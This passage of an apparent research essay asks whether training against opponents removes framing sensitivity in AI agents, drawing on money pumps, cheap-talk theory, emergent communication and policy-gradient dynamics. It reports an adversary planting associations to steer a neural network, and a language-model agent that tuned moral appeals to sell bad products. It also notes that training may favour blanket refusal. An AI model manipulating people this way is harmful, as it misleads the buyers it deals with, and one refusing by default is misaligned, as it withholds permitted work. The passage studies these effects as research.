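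Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. He considers it irrational for an agent to stick to its plan when it now prefers to deviate, because only the options still open should matter and the plan's original purpose no longer counts. If making the plan changes the agent's preferences so that it no longer wants to deviate, the agent avoids exploitation by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable, which suggests that something was wrong with them. If the agent can bind itself so that deviating becomes impossible, it has an option that was not in the original problem, and an exploiter could choose a situation in which using that option is not worthwhile.

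The second of these replies supports the exploitation argument, which predicts such a change of preferences. The other two concern what is rational, whereas the Cost premise concerns only what happens to the coins. Gustafsson says that his argument isn't meant to show that consistent preferences are useful, or that anybody is likely to meet a money pump. A stubborn agent that refuses all ten swaps keeps its 100 coins, whether or not its reasons are rational.

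An agent that avoids a framing pump by planning ahead does so by ignoring the wording of each offer, so for as long as the plan lasts, it acts much like an agent whose preferences don't depend on framing. In *Money pumping*, Armstrong similarly remarks that agents that violate one of the axioms of expected utility can look ahead, compensate for the coming pump, and so act as if they obeyed the axiom.

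The plan can still depend on the frame. If the agent hears the loss description first, it may plan to swap X for Y once, pay 1 coin, and refuse all further trades. If it hears the gain description first, it decides to keep X. The agent is still framing-sensitive, because what it ends up with depends on the description, but resolute choice limits its loss to 1 coin, however long the trader goes on. Resolute choice fails if the agent can't remember its plan from one offer to the next.

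### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Another objection concerns agents that can't rank all their options. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, asks us to imagine somebody who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If that person considered the two equally good, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, and we can't represent it as maximising expected utility.

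Gaps in an agent's preferences leave room for framing. If the agent has no preference between the egg and the album, the wording may determine which one it picks, and it never acts against a preference. But it seems open to a money pump. It can swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it also has no preference between those two. It then has something it likes strictly less than what it started with.

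Thornley's answer is that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg won't later accept the egg minus a dollar. Thornley claims that this policy makes the agent immune to every money pump that exploits gaps. He also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can use backward induction.

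The second claim has a short proof. An agent that looks ahead moves to a later choice only if at least one result it could reach there is no worse than what it gives up. Suppose that, at the later choice, the policy rules out option B because B is worse than an earlier option A, and the agent has to take C although it likes C less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Every available option is then worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would not have reached this choice.

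Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, an agent may follow any plan that remains after inferior plans are eliminated, unless a strictly better remaining plan was available to it earlier. Petersen shows that such an agent avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, including in many situations that involve uncertainty. An agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers is also safe from the egg pump, but it misses some gains, as Thornley points out in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents*. If it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap and never reach the second.

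Gustafsson's money pump is meant to exploit agents with gaps in their preferences, but it assumes that options given up earlier don't affect what it is rational to choose now. Thornley's policy deliberately violates that assumption. In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that an agent following the policy picks one plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen replies that the agent could just as well have picked another plan and might do so next time, whereas an agent with a strict preference would not. The dispute makes little difference to a trader, who gets nothing from the agent on either account.

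However, Thornley's policy has a practical weakness when the exploiter controls the wording. To refuse the egg minus a dollar, the agent has to recognise it as a worse version of what it gave up. If the trader first calls the egg a jewelled ornament by a Russian court goldsmith and later an antique egg with a small discount, a framing-sensitive agent may not see that both descriptions refer to the same object. If it doesn't, the policy doesn't apply and the pump works.

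The policy also gives no protection in matching pennies. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between showing heads and showing tails and lets the frame decide, so that it shows heads 80% of the time under frame A. It can follow Thornley's policy perfectly, since nobody offers it a trade and it never gives up anything it could later remember, but an opponent who picks frame A and shows heads still wins an average of 0.6 coins a round. Foresight and planning help only if they change how the agent plays. Against an opponent who sees the frame, it can avoid exploitation only by playing 50/50 under both frames.

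## Opponents who choose the wording

In matching pennies, the framing-sensitive agent lost the most to an opponent who picked the cover story. The Opportunity premise is that opponents in training have this kind of control and find the stories that do harm. Picking the story is in effect sending the agent a message, and game theorists have worked out in some detail how a reader should interpret a message from someone with his own interests.

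### A frame as a message

Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing, bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged. A payoff-irrelevant frame chosen by the other player meets all three conditions. It can still be informative if the sender's choice of words depends on something the sender knows and the reader doesn't.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a fact and a receiver whose action then affects them both. They proved that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in. In the usual textbook example, an adviser knows the agent's ideal bet, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 coins. The adviser would like the agent to bet 10 coins more than that. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual bet and their own ideal.

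If the agent took exact figures at face value, the adviser would add 10 to each. The agent would learn to subtract 10, and the adviser would then add more. But the adviser can credibly choose between two messages, "small" when the ideal bet is below 30 and "large" when it is above. The agent bets 15 when it hears "small" and 65 when it hears "large", the midpoints of the two ranges. When the ideal bet is exactly 30, the adviser would like a bet of 40, which is 25 away from both, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. When the ideal bet is lower he prefers a bet of 15, and when it is higher he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

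| Extra coins the adviser wants in the bet | Most ranges he can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, so the message carries nothing |

An agent that ignored the adviser would always bet 50 and lose about 833 on average. With two messages, its average loss falls to about 308, and the adviser's falls by the same amount. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as its preferences and the adviser's become more alike.

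Adding free messages to a zero-sum game doesn't change its value. The agent can guarantee itself the original value by playing a minimax strategy and ignoring what the opponent writes, and the opponent can hold the agent to that value by writing the same thing regardless of what he knows. Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium, which the glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one where the sender's messages don't depend on what he knows and the receiver's actions don't depend on the messages.

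This supports the exploitation argument for pure adversaries, since an agent that plays perfectly against them has no use for their wording. It also shows that an agent that always ignored wording would lose useful information from advisers. An agent that deals with both adversaries and advisers has to learn whose wording to ignore. Even an adversary's wording can be useful if he plays badly. If he tends to pick frame A when he is about to show heads, an agent that notices can profit from it.

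Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of artificial agents that develop their own languages, describe two relevant measures. Positive signalling is the extent to which messages reflect what the sender knows or does, and positive listening is the extent to which they change what the receiver does. When a framing-sensitive agent faces a competent adversary, there is positive listening without positive signalling, because the agent responds to wording that doesn't reflect what the adversary knows or does.

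### What trained agents do with a free channel

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) ran an early test with agents that learned entirely by reinforcement, described in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. Two agents had to divide a pool of up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had a private value for each kind of item, so a good division gave every item to whichever agent valued it more. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached no agreement within a random limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing.

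The agents had up to two channels. One showed each proposal to the other agent, and accepted proposals were binding. The other carried strings of symbols that had no initial meaning and were not binding. Agents with only the symbol channel had to accept or reject proposals they couldn't see. Selfish agents received the value of their own share as reward, and prosocial agents received the sum of both shares. The table gives the agents' joint value as a fraction of the best possible, averaged over 20 training runs.

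| Agents | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The symbols did not help the selfish agents, whose results with and without them differed by far less than results varied from game to game. Their messages consisted mostly of one symbol, and which agent took all the items was random. Prosocial agents used the same symbols to reach almost perfect divisions.

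Cao and colleagues thought this agreed with Crawford and Sobel, whom they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That reading is too strong, because in the betting example the adviser's interests diverge by 10 coins and he can still send two useful messages. Dividing the vegetables isn't a zero-sum game either, since both agents can gain by trading things they value little for things they value a lot. Cao and colleagues suspected the result arose partly because their agents had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a broken promise.

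*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tests the whole range between shared and opposed interests. A sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle, and each does better the closer the receiver's choice is to its own target. The angle between the targets measures the conflict, from none at 0° to complete at 180°, where one gains what the other loses. The amount of information passed fell as the angle grew, becoming negligible from 120° and zero at 180°, much as the theory predicts. The paper also reports that, after a slight modification, competing agents do learn to communicate in the vegetable game.

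Work on learners in Crawford and Sobel's own game suggests the same. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reports that in simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, messages tended to become less informative as the sender's and receiver's preferences moved apart. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), which analyses receivers that learn faster than senders, is more pessimistic, concluding that reinforcement learning never settles on a stable language when preferences are misaligned.

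Agents that begin with meaningless symbols tend to end up ignoring their opponents' messages, as the exploitation argument would predict. But they started with no habit of responding to those symbols, so there was nothing for an opponent to exploit or for training to remove. These experiments show that framing sensitivity doesn't easily develop between opponents, which is a weaker claim than that training removes it where it already exists.

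Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, studied whether a hostile sender can make a learner respond to useless messages. Their "victim" learned a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, while an adversary added extra numbers to its observations. The numbers depended only on the current state of the task and did not affect the rewards or what happened next. Lu and colleagues proved that the adversary cannot influence a learner that keeps a separate table entry for each combination of state and message, as long as the learner starts by treating all messages alike. This is because each state always comes with the same message, and learning about one state does not change the entries for the others. They also proved that any learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, though the messages may slow it down.

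Neural networks have neither protection, because they use the same parameters for every situation, so an update in one changes their responses in others. During training, an adversary could stop the network from solving its task. It could also plant an association and use it afterwards to control the network, for instance by making a robot arm reach for a circle the adversary chose. A sender with the opposite goal helped the network learn faster.

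The messages were present from the start of training, and the victim would have lost nothing by ignoring them. Reward alone still didn't produce a network that ignored them. But the adversary had a large advantage. It kept its messages fixed during each victim's training and improved them between victims, which took more than 8 million victims on the pole-balancing task. Each victim was trained from scratch, so none could carry over what an earlier one had learned, whereas in self-play both sides would adapt.

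Language models start a game with habits acquired from text, so an opponent's words can influence them from the first round. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let pairs of small open models exchange a sentence before each round of a repeated game. They used four models and four games, each presented through six stories. Without messages, the models switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time, largely because two of them alternated almost mechanically. With messages, they switched 18.9% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the switching rate fell by 45.8 percentage points. Messages also made the models cooperate more often and raised their average payoffs.

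None of these models had extra training for the games, so the result shows how strongly a free message affects a language model before any opponent has had a chance to exploit it. The response wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the models didn't know when the game would end, and cooperation can be sensible when a partner may retaliate later. Messages made the models switch more often in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, all with social or team stories.

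Repeated dealing doesn't automatically lead to the threats that Cao and colleagues thought might make talk credible. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) let two language-model traders exchange messages during sessions of 200 periods, through a channel that affected neither prices nor profits. For one model, Qwen3-8B, a judge classified 71% of the sampled messages as proposing to act together. Yet in four runs, no message contained words such as "punish", "retaliate" or "betray".

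### Searching for words that work

An opponent can exploit a model's sensitivity to wording only if he can find wording that works. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes an agent that searched for such wording automatically. Arnold entered it in the GLEE competition, where agents bargain, negotiate and sell to a shared pool of human and AI opponents. Formulas from game theory chose the agent's numerical moves, and a language model wrote the accompanying messages. Each message used one of five moral appeals (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity).

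The agent chose appeals by Thompson sampling. It kept an estimate of each appeal's success rate and of how uncertain that estimate was. For each choice, it drew a random plausible value from every estimate, used the appeal with the highest draw, and updated that appeal's estimate after seeing the result. Such procedures, known as bandit algorithms, move towards whatever has worked while still occasionally trying the alternatives.

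In the persuasion game, the seller knows whether a product is good, but the buyer doesn't. The seller always wants a sale, while the buyer wants only good products. Arnold used a word list to sort 9,337 of the agent's messages by their main appeal and counted how often the buyer bought.

| Dominant appeal | All messages | Sales pitches only | Pitches for bad products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 65.8% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
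| Purity | 57.3% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Fairness | 56.1% | 63.9% | 74.1% |
| Authority | 49.2% | 52.1% | 70.5% |
| Care | 30.9% | 49.8% | 59.6% |

Half of the care messages were honest advice not to buy, which buyers were right to follow. Without these messages, the gap between loyalty and care falls from 34.8 to 18.6 points. Among pitches that recommended a bad product, the gap is 13.9 points.

A buyer could reasonably respond to an appeal that honest sellers used more often, but this agent's loyalty pitches were, if anything, slightly less honest than its care pitches. Arnold's counts imply that about 21% of the loyalty pitches were for bad products, against about 19% of the care pitches. Buyers were still more willing to buy after the loyalty pitches.

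The pattern looks like an exploitable response to wording, but the agent didn't assign appeals at random. It repeated appeals that had just succeeded, so buyers who were ready to buy anything would have seen a different mix from suspicious ones. The last column of the table shows how much such selection can matter. For every appeal, buyers were more likely to accept a pitch for a bad product than a pitch in general, probably because the agent stopped bluffing after three refusals in a row, so its bluffs went mostly to willing buyers. Arnold calls all his results correlational and says that only a randomised experiment could establish that the appeals caused the sales.

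Wording mattered much less when the offer included a number. In the bargaining game, in which two players split a sum, opponents accepted between 12.4% and 18.1% of offers depending on the appeal, a small but statistically detectable difference. In the negotiation game, where a buyer and a seller agree a price, acceptance ranged from 2.8% to 5.1%, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.059). Arnold suggests that wording matters most when the other player has no other information. If so, the Cost premise is strongest in games where opponents' words are the main evidence about payoffs, and a strict test of framing is also hardest in those games.

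The agent's search was also rather limited, since it had only five appeals to choose from and typically met the same opponent only once or twice. It finished 55th of 198 teams, and its rating in the persuasion game peaked slightly below the median of the field. When opponents playing as buyers kept track of the seller's record, they bought less for the rest of the game after discovering a single bluff. They seem to have protected themselves by distrusting the seller, which they could do while still being sensitive to wording.

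Arnold cites an older, less reassuring result from NegotiationArena, a test platform that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024. On that platform, negotiations between language models depended strongly on surface tactics in the messages. Arnold's own agent kept its numerical decisions separate from its messages, so rhetoric could not change its price directly.

*Beyond Vibe Decision Theory*, a 2025 study of language models in several strategic scenarios, found that cooperative wording in a competitive setting raised cooperation by up to 34%, while competitive wording in a cooperative setting changed behaviour by at most 2%. The experiments were exploratory. But the larger effect is the one an opponent would want, because a player who intends to defect gains when the other player cooperates.

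An opponent can gain much more from a message than the agent loses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning, suppose a message makes the agent cooperate 34 percentage points more often with an opponent who always defects. Each time the agent cooperates instead of defecting, the opponent gets 10 points instead of 3 and the agent gets 2 instead of 3. On average, the message earns the opponent 2.38 points and loses the agent 0.34. The opponent's training therefore strongly favors sending the message, while the agent's training only weakly favors resisting it. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's gain would equal the agent's loss.

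### When exploiters compete for the same victim

Economists have another reason to doubt that inconsistent agents lose much. Suppose a rival to the trader in the framing pump offers the same swaps for half a coin instead of 1. The first trader can then undercut the rival, and the price falls until swaps are free, so the agent keeps its 100 coins even though it still trades in a cycle.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a general result of this kind. Consumers in their model may have preferences that change over time in almost any way, and may hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour. In a competitive equilibrium, none of them falls for a money pump (also called a Dutch book). A monopolist could exploit some of these consumers, but competitors bid the profits away. The theorem concerns changes over time rather than changes of wording, so applying it to framing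 is an analogy, though the undercutting works the same way.

Trading costs weaken the protection. If each swap costs a trader 0.1 coins to process, competition can't push the price below that, and ten swaps cost the agent 1 coin even though no trader profits. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that Dutch books are plausible in markets with trading costs only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. A framing-sensitive agent makes that mistake when it doesn't foresee the next change of description.

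Other markets offer less protection. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, examined people who decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one person who already has, and who buy if that person did well. If a ticket costs 3 coins and pays 10 with probability 0.2, one observer in five sees a winner and buys, losing 1 coin on average. Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in a worthless asset. An agent that overvalues a lottery because of how somebody describes it is closer to these buyers, who misjudge the asset, than to Laibson and Yariv's consumers, who misjudge themselves.

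Unlike those two models, *Competitive Framing* (Spiegler, 2013) lets the sellers choose the description. Two firms compete for one customer, and each chooses both an offer and a free marketing message. The two messages together determine the customer's frame. In one example, each firm shows its price as a bar on a chart and chooses where the vertical axis starts. An axis that starts near the prices makes the difference between them look large. The customer buys the cheaper product if the difference looks large enough, and otherwise picks at random. If the two charts have different axes, he notices the trick and imagines an axis that starts at zero.

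In equilibrium, neither firm manipulates the chart. The more expensive firm would lose from an exaggerated difference, and it can prevent one by starting its own axis at zero. The minimax reasoning from zero-sum games applies here because the firms' market shares always add up to one. But a monopolist whose customer has an outside alternative would manipulate the frame.

Competition can remove the manipulation, but the customer still pays for his insensitivity to small price differences. If the smallest difference he notices is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, both firms charge 0.4 for something that costs them nothing. A regulator who forced both axes to start at 0.1 would lower the price to 0.36, because exaggerating the difference makes undercutting more profitable.

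Competition doesn't always remove the manipulation either. In another of Spiegler's examples, two lenders offer loans whose interest is either fixed or linked to inflation. A customer who thinks in money terms sees the fixed loan as safe, while one who thinks in terms of purchasing power sees the linked loan as safe. If a customer adopts the frame of whichever offer he sees first, each lender chooses between the two kinds of loan at random and both make a profit, which grows with his dislike of the risk. But if he thinks in terms of purchasing power whenever either offer suggests it, the profit disappears and he gets the same loan as a rational customer.

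The outcome therefore depends on what the agent does when it sees two conflicting descriptions at once. Spiegler points out that psychologists showed the gain and loss versions of the disease problem to separate groups, because most people who saw both would probably have noticed that they were equivalent.

Training against one opponent resembles the monopoly case. Nobody undercuts the opponent or offers a conflicting description, so if the rules let him choose the wording, he can keep whatever he wins by it. The agent's losses are then largest, and so is the pressure on it to change.

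Training against many opponents resembles the competitive market only if several of them bid for the agent at the same time. In most multi-agent training, the agent meets its opponents one by one, as in the GLEE competition, and each is a monopolist during its game. Adding opponents to such training exposes the agent to more kinds of wording but doesn't limit what any one opponent can take from it.

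Opponents who compete for the agent's trade may shield it from the losses that were supposed to train away its framing sensitivity. An agent that has swapped X for Y and back a thousand times at no charge has had no reason to stop. If it later deals with a single trader who charges for each swap, it will lose as much as it would have before training.

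## How a loss changes the trained policy

An opponent who picks the cover story can make a framing-sensitive agent lose every round. Whether training then makes the agent less sensitive depends on the last two premises: that the loss changes the trait that caused it (Transmission), and that the change is towards invariance (Direction). Matching pennies is simple enough that we can trace each step from the coins played to the change in the policy.

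### From coins to parameters

The agent in the earlier example shows heads with probability 0.8 under frame A and 0.4 under frame B, and wins 1 coin when the faces differ. Suppose training can adjust one number, θ, for each frame, and the agent's chance of heads under that frame is the logistic function of θ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A θ of 0 gives a chance of 0.5. The agent starts with θ at about 1.39 for A and −0.41 for B.

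Let q be the opponent's chance of heads under the same frame. The agent wins with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q and loses with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so its average payoff is −(2p − 1)(2q − 1). If frame f comes up with probability P(f), it adds P(f) times that amount to the agent's overall average. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is the slope of the logistic function. The gradient, the rate at which the agent's average payoff changes with θ, is therefore:

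−2 × P(f) × p(1 − p) × (2q − 1)

Policy-gradient training, a common kind of reinforcement learning, changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. A negative gradient makes heads less likely under that frame, and a positive one makes heads more likely.

| Opponent | Gradient for A | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks A and shows heads | −0.32 | 0 |
| Sees which of two equally likely frames is in force, and replies best to each | −0.16 | +0.24 |
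| Doesn't see which of two equally likely frames is in force, and always shows heads | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| Shows heads and tails at random, 50/50 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the first entry is −2 × 1 × 0.16 × 1, because p(1 − p) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The opponent in the second row pushes the agent towards 50/50 under both frames, as the exploitation argument predicts.

Training against the opponent in the third row makes the agent show heads less often under both frames, even though it already shows heads too rarely under B. If the training steps are small and the opponent keeps showing heads as long as that wins on average, the agent stops losing once it shows heads about 72% of the time under A and 28% under B. The gap between the frames has then grown from 40 to 44 percentage points, so the agent is slightly more sensitive to framing than before.

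A training procedure has to estimate the gradient from the rounds played. The simplest method multiplies the payoff of each round by 1 − p if the agent showed heads, or by −p if it showed tails. Against the first opponent, the agent shows heads and loses in 80% of rounds, which contributes 0.8 × (−1) × 0.2 = −0.16. It shows tails and wins in the other 20%, which contributes 0.2 × 1 × (−0.8) = −0.16. The sum is the −0.32 in the table. The method needs no information about why the agent lost.

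Training works much more slowly if the agent receives only one score for a long game, such as the total of 100 rounds. Changing the result of one round changes that total by at most 2. If each of the other 99 rounds scores +1 or −1 about equally often, they add noise with a standard deviation of about 10. Training then needs about 100 times as many games to estimate the gradient as well as it would with a separate score for each round.

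### When the correction is strong enough

Each factor in the gradient corresponds to a condition that the exploitation argument depends on. The factor 2q − 1 is zero unless the opponent favours one face, so training corrects the policy only if he has found the exploit and is using it. The factor P(f) is the share of rounds in which the frame comes up. If he uses frame A in one round out of a thousand, the correction is a thousandth as strong as it would be if he used it in every round.

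The factor p(1 − p) shrinks the gradient when an agent almost always makes the same choice. An agent that shows heads 99% of the time under A loses 0.98 coins a round to the first opponent, compared with 0.6 for an agent that shows heads 80% of the time. But its gradient is only about −0.02, a sixteenth of the other agent's. This kind of training therefore corrects the most extreme habits most slowly at first, although they lead to the largest losses. GPT-4's near-certain cooperation in the story about two friends would be one such habit.

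The average loss must also exceed the cost of the repair, such as the extra computation needed to restate every problem in neutral terms. If frame A comes up once in 100 rounds and the agent loses 0.6 coins each time, removing the weakness saves an average of 0.006 coins a round. If the repair costs more than that, training will favour keeping the weakness.

If all the conditions hold and the opponent knows every frame, he starts with A, the most exploitable frame, and uses it until the agent's chance of heads under it drops to 0.6. A and B then each earn him 0.2 coins a round. After that he uses whichever frame earns more, so the agent's play under both frames moves to 50/50 together.

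So far the agent has had a separate number for each frame, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many situations. Suppose instead that one number sets the agent's lean towards heads under both frames, and a second adds to it only under A. An opponent who always picks A and shows heads pushes both numbers down equally. By the time the agent plays 50/50 under A, its chance of heads under B has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25, so anybody who then switches to B wins 0.5 coins a round instead of 0.2. A correction that spreads to other frames helps only where the agent was making the same mistake. If the agent had started by showing heads 70% of the time under B, the same correction would have brought that down to 54%.

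### Learners that chase each other

The second opponent in the table always plays the best reply. In competitive training the opponent usually has to learn too, and may learn no faster than the agent. Suppose both follow their gradients at the same rate. Under frame A the agent starts at 80% heads and the opponent at 50%.

The opponent gains by matching the agent, so he starts to show more heads, and the agent responds by showing fewer. When the agent reaches 50% heads, the opponent has reached 80%, so the agent keeps shifting toward tails because tails still wins more often. It reaches 20% heads just as the opponent comes back to 50%. The opponent still gains from showing tails, so the movement repeats in the other direction until the agent is back at 80%.

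With very small steps, the quantity 1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)) never changes, so the two players circle the 50/50 equilibrium forever without approaching it. With steps of ordinary size, the quantity grows a little at every step, so the swings get wider.

The same thing happens under frame B, where the agent swings between 40% and 60%. If the opponent sees the frame and learns a separate reply to each, the agent's play cycles by different amounts under the two frames, and at almost any moment the agent is framing-sensitive. Its wins and losses cancel over a full cycle, so it earns the same average reward as an agent that always plays 50/50.

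Testing the agent at slightly different moments in training may therefore give very different results. If the agent picked one of its own past versions at random each round, it would play 50/50 overall under both frames. The swings also disappear if the opponent learns much faster than the agent, since the opponent then always stays close to its best reply, or if the agent's steps shrink over time so that it doesn't overshoot.

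### Habits that cost nothing

Against an opponent who plays 50/50, the agent's expected gradient is zero, but its policy still changes because each lucky win or unlucky loss produces an update. If the agent starts at 50/50 and the learning rate is 0.02, each round moves θ up or down by about 0.01. After 10,000 rounds, these changes typically add up to about 1 in either direction, which shifts the chance of heads from 50% to 73% or 27%. Since θ for A and θ for B change separately, an agent that began frame-invariant becomes framing-sensitive.

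Biologists call this kind of change drift. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) uses drift to explain a puzzle in the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. The responder can accept the offer or refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept anything, and a proposer who knows this should offer as little as possible. In experiments, however, the most common offer is often half, and people frequently refuse low offers.

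Gale and colleagues simulated a large population of proposers and a large population of responders who divided 40 units. Each proposer had a fixed offer, and each responder had a smallest offer he would accept. The populations changed according to the replicator equation, under which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. The same equation produces the swings from 80% to 20% and back in matching pennies. When all strategies started equally common, proposers settled on offering 9 units, a little over 20% of the total, while standard theory predicts an offer of 1 unit.

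They did so because a responder who would refuse 5 units loses only when somebody offers 5 units. Once almost everybody offers 9, that hardly ever happens, so responders face almost no pressure to drop the habit of refusing. Enough of them keep it that proposers would earn less from low offers and have no reason to make them.

The pressure on responders to accept low offers is easiest to see in a simplified game with only two offers. A high offer gives both players 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. If a share x of proposers make the high offer and a share y of responders would accept the low one, y grows at the rate y(1 − y)(1 − x). The factor 1 − x, the share of low offers, plays the same role as P(f) in matching pennies. When 99% of offers are high, the pressure is a hundredth of what it would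 be if all offers were low.

Gale and colleagues then added noise by having a small fraction of players learn a strategy at random. Noise among proposers produces more low offers, which puts more pressure on responders to accept them. Noise among responders pushes them towards an even split between accepting and refusing, and low offers are worthwhile for proposers only if more than two thirds of responders accept. In the cut-down game, refusal can survive if the noise is about 5.8 times as strong among responders as among proposers, however weak the noise is in both groups. In the full game with equal noise in both groups, proposers usually ended up offering 7 units.

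Responders might well be noisier, because mistakes are more likely when less is at stake. When Gale and colleagues included this in their model, proposers offered 9 in all 16 settings they reported. They warn against taking the number seriously, since it depends on the form of the noise. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* adds that a simplified game is a reliable guide only if it is explicitly linked to the full game.

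Their theory is also a theory of framing. They describe a player as a mechanism that responds to a stimulus, which includes the context of the game and the description of its rules. For example, it might matter whether the two players are a monopolist and a buyer or the joint winners of a lottery. A player who faces many games sometimes learns a strategy that belongs to a different one. They think this is how habits from everyday bargaining get into the laboratory, where refusing a low offer doesn't earn a player a reputation for toughness. They explain tipping in restaurants that the customer will never visit again in much the same way, arguing that the sums are too small and the occasions too rare for the habit to disappear.

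The result covers a wide range of smooth learning rules, under which players change their behavior only slowly in response to a small difference in payoff. It doesn't cover players who switch immediately to the better option, however slight its advantage. Policy-gradient training is also smooth, so small losses are likely to leave framing sensitivity in place there too.

Drift could also undo a correction. Once the agent plays 50/50 under frame A, an opponent gains nothing by choosing A and may stop. P(A) then falls to zero, and the agent's play under A can drift from 50/50 again. An opponent that occasionally returns to A restores the pressure to play 50/50, but if the opponent no longer tries A, or a new opponent never has, the agent can end training with the weakness it started with.

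### Other ways to stop losing

Even a strong and lasting correction might not teach the agent to compare payoffs, because the agent could also stop losing in other ways, such as refusing every trade. The table shows how the possible repairs would look in tests.

| What the agent has learned | New wording of the same game | Honest advice from a partner | Same wording, different payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
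| To compare payoffs | Plays the same | Uses it | Adjusts |
| To ignore all messages | Plays the same | Ignores it | Adjusts, if it learns the payoffs some other way |
| To watch for the wordings that opponents abused | Changes its play | Uses it | Usually adjusts |
| To refuse to play | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| To use one rigid strategy | Plays the same | Ignores it | Doesn't adjust |

All five agents would pass a test that only replayed the frames from training. Testing new wordings would catch the third agent, which has memorised a list. Memorising is presumably more likely when the agent meets only a few harmful wordings, since it can easily learn them one at a time. If an opponent keeps producing new ones, an agent with a general repair doesn't have to lose to each wording before learning to handle it.

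An agent that ignores all messages does well with new wordings, and perfectly well against a competent adversary. To find its weakness, a tester needs to pair it with a partner who sends useful messages, like the adviser in the earlier betting example.

Rigidity shows up when the payoffs change. Suppose the agent in matching pennies now loses 3 coins instead of 1 when both coins show heads. It should show heads a third of the time, which limits its average loss to a third of a coin per round. An agent that learned to play 50/50 regardless of the payoffs loses one coin per round on average to an opponent who always shows heads. GPT-3.5 showed this kind of invariance when it defected in almost every game.

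Refusing to play is hard to fault if the agent meets only strong opponents. In the version of matching pennies where it may pass, always passing is as safe as playing heads and tails 50/50. But passing is a bad policy against a weak opponent. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, an agent that always shows tails wins 0.4 coins a round on average, and one that passes wins nothing. A tester therefore needs to include games where playing is worth more than passing.

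People seem to rely on refusal a good deal. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that ordinary people encounter open money pumps mainly in confidence tricks. They suggest that simple rules, such as not responding to unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, probably protect people more than consistent preferences do.

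Gradient training changes the agent's policy in whichever direction raises reward fastest from its current state. A model that already declines many requests may need only a small change to decline more, while learning to compare payoffs across descriptions could take many small changes that don't raise reward until most of them are in place. If so, training on a narrow range of opponents and games would favour cruder repairs such as declining more often, which would lose reward across a varied range.

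### What losses did to people

Economists have tested something close to the exploitation argument on people, using a pattern called preference reversal. Subjects compare a "P bet", which has a high probability of a modest prize such as $4, with a "$ bet", which has a lower probability of a bigger prize such as $16. Many choose the P bet when asked which they would rather play, yet put a higher price on the $ bet when asked what each is worth. Only the question changes, so this is closely related to framing sensitivity, although choosing and pricing are different tasks and not just different wordings of one.

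Real money did not remove preference reversals. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reviews the evidence, including a 1979 experiment by Grether and Plott. When subjects received a fixed fee, 29% of their answers combined a choice of the P bet with a higher price for the $ bet. When subjects played or sold the bets for real money, 26% did.

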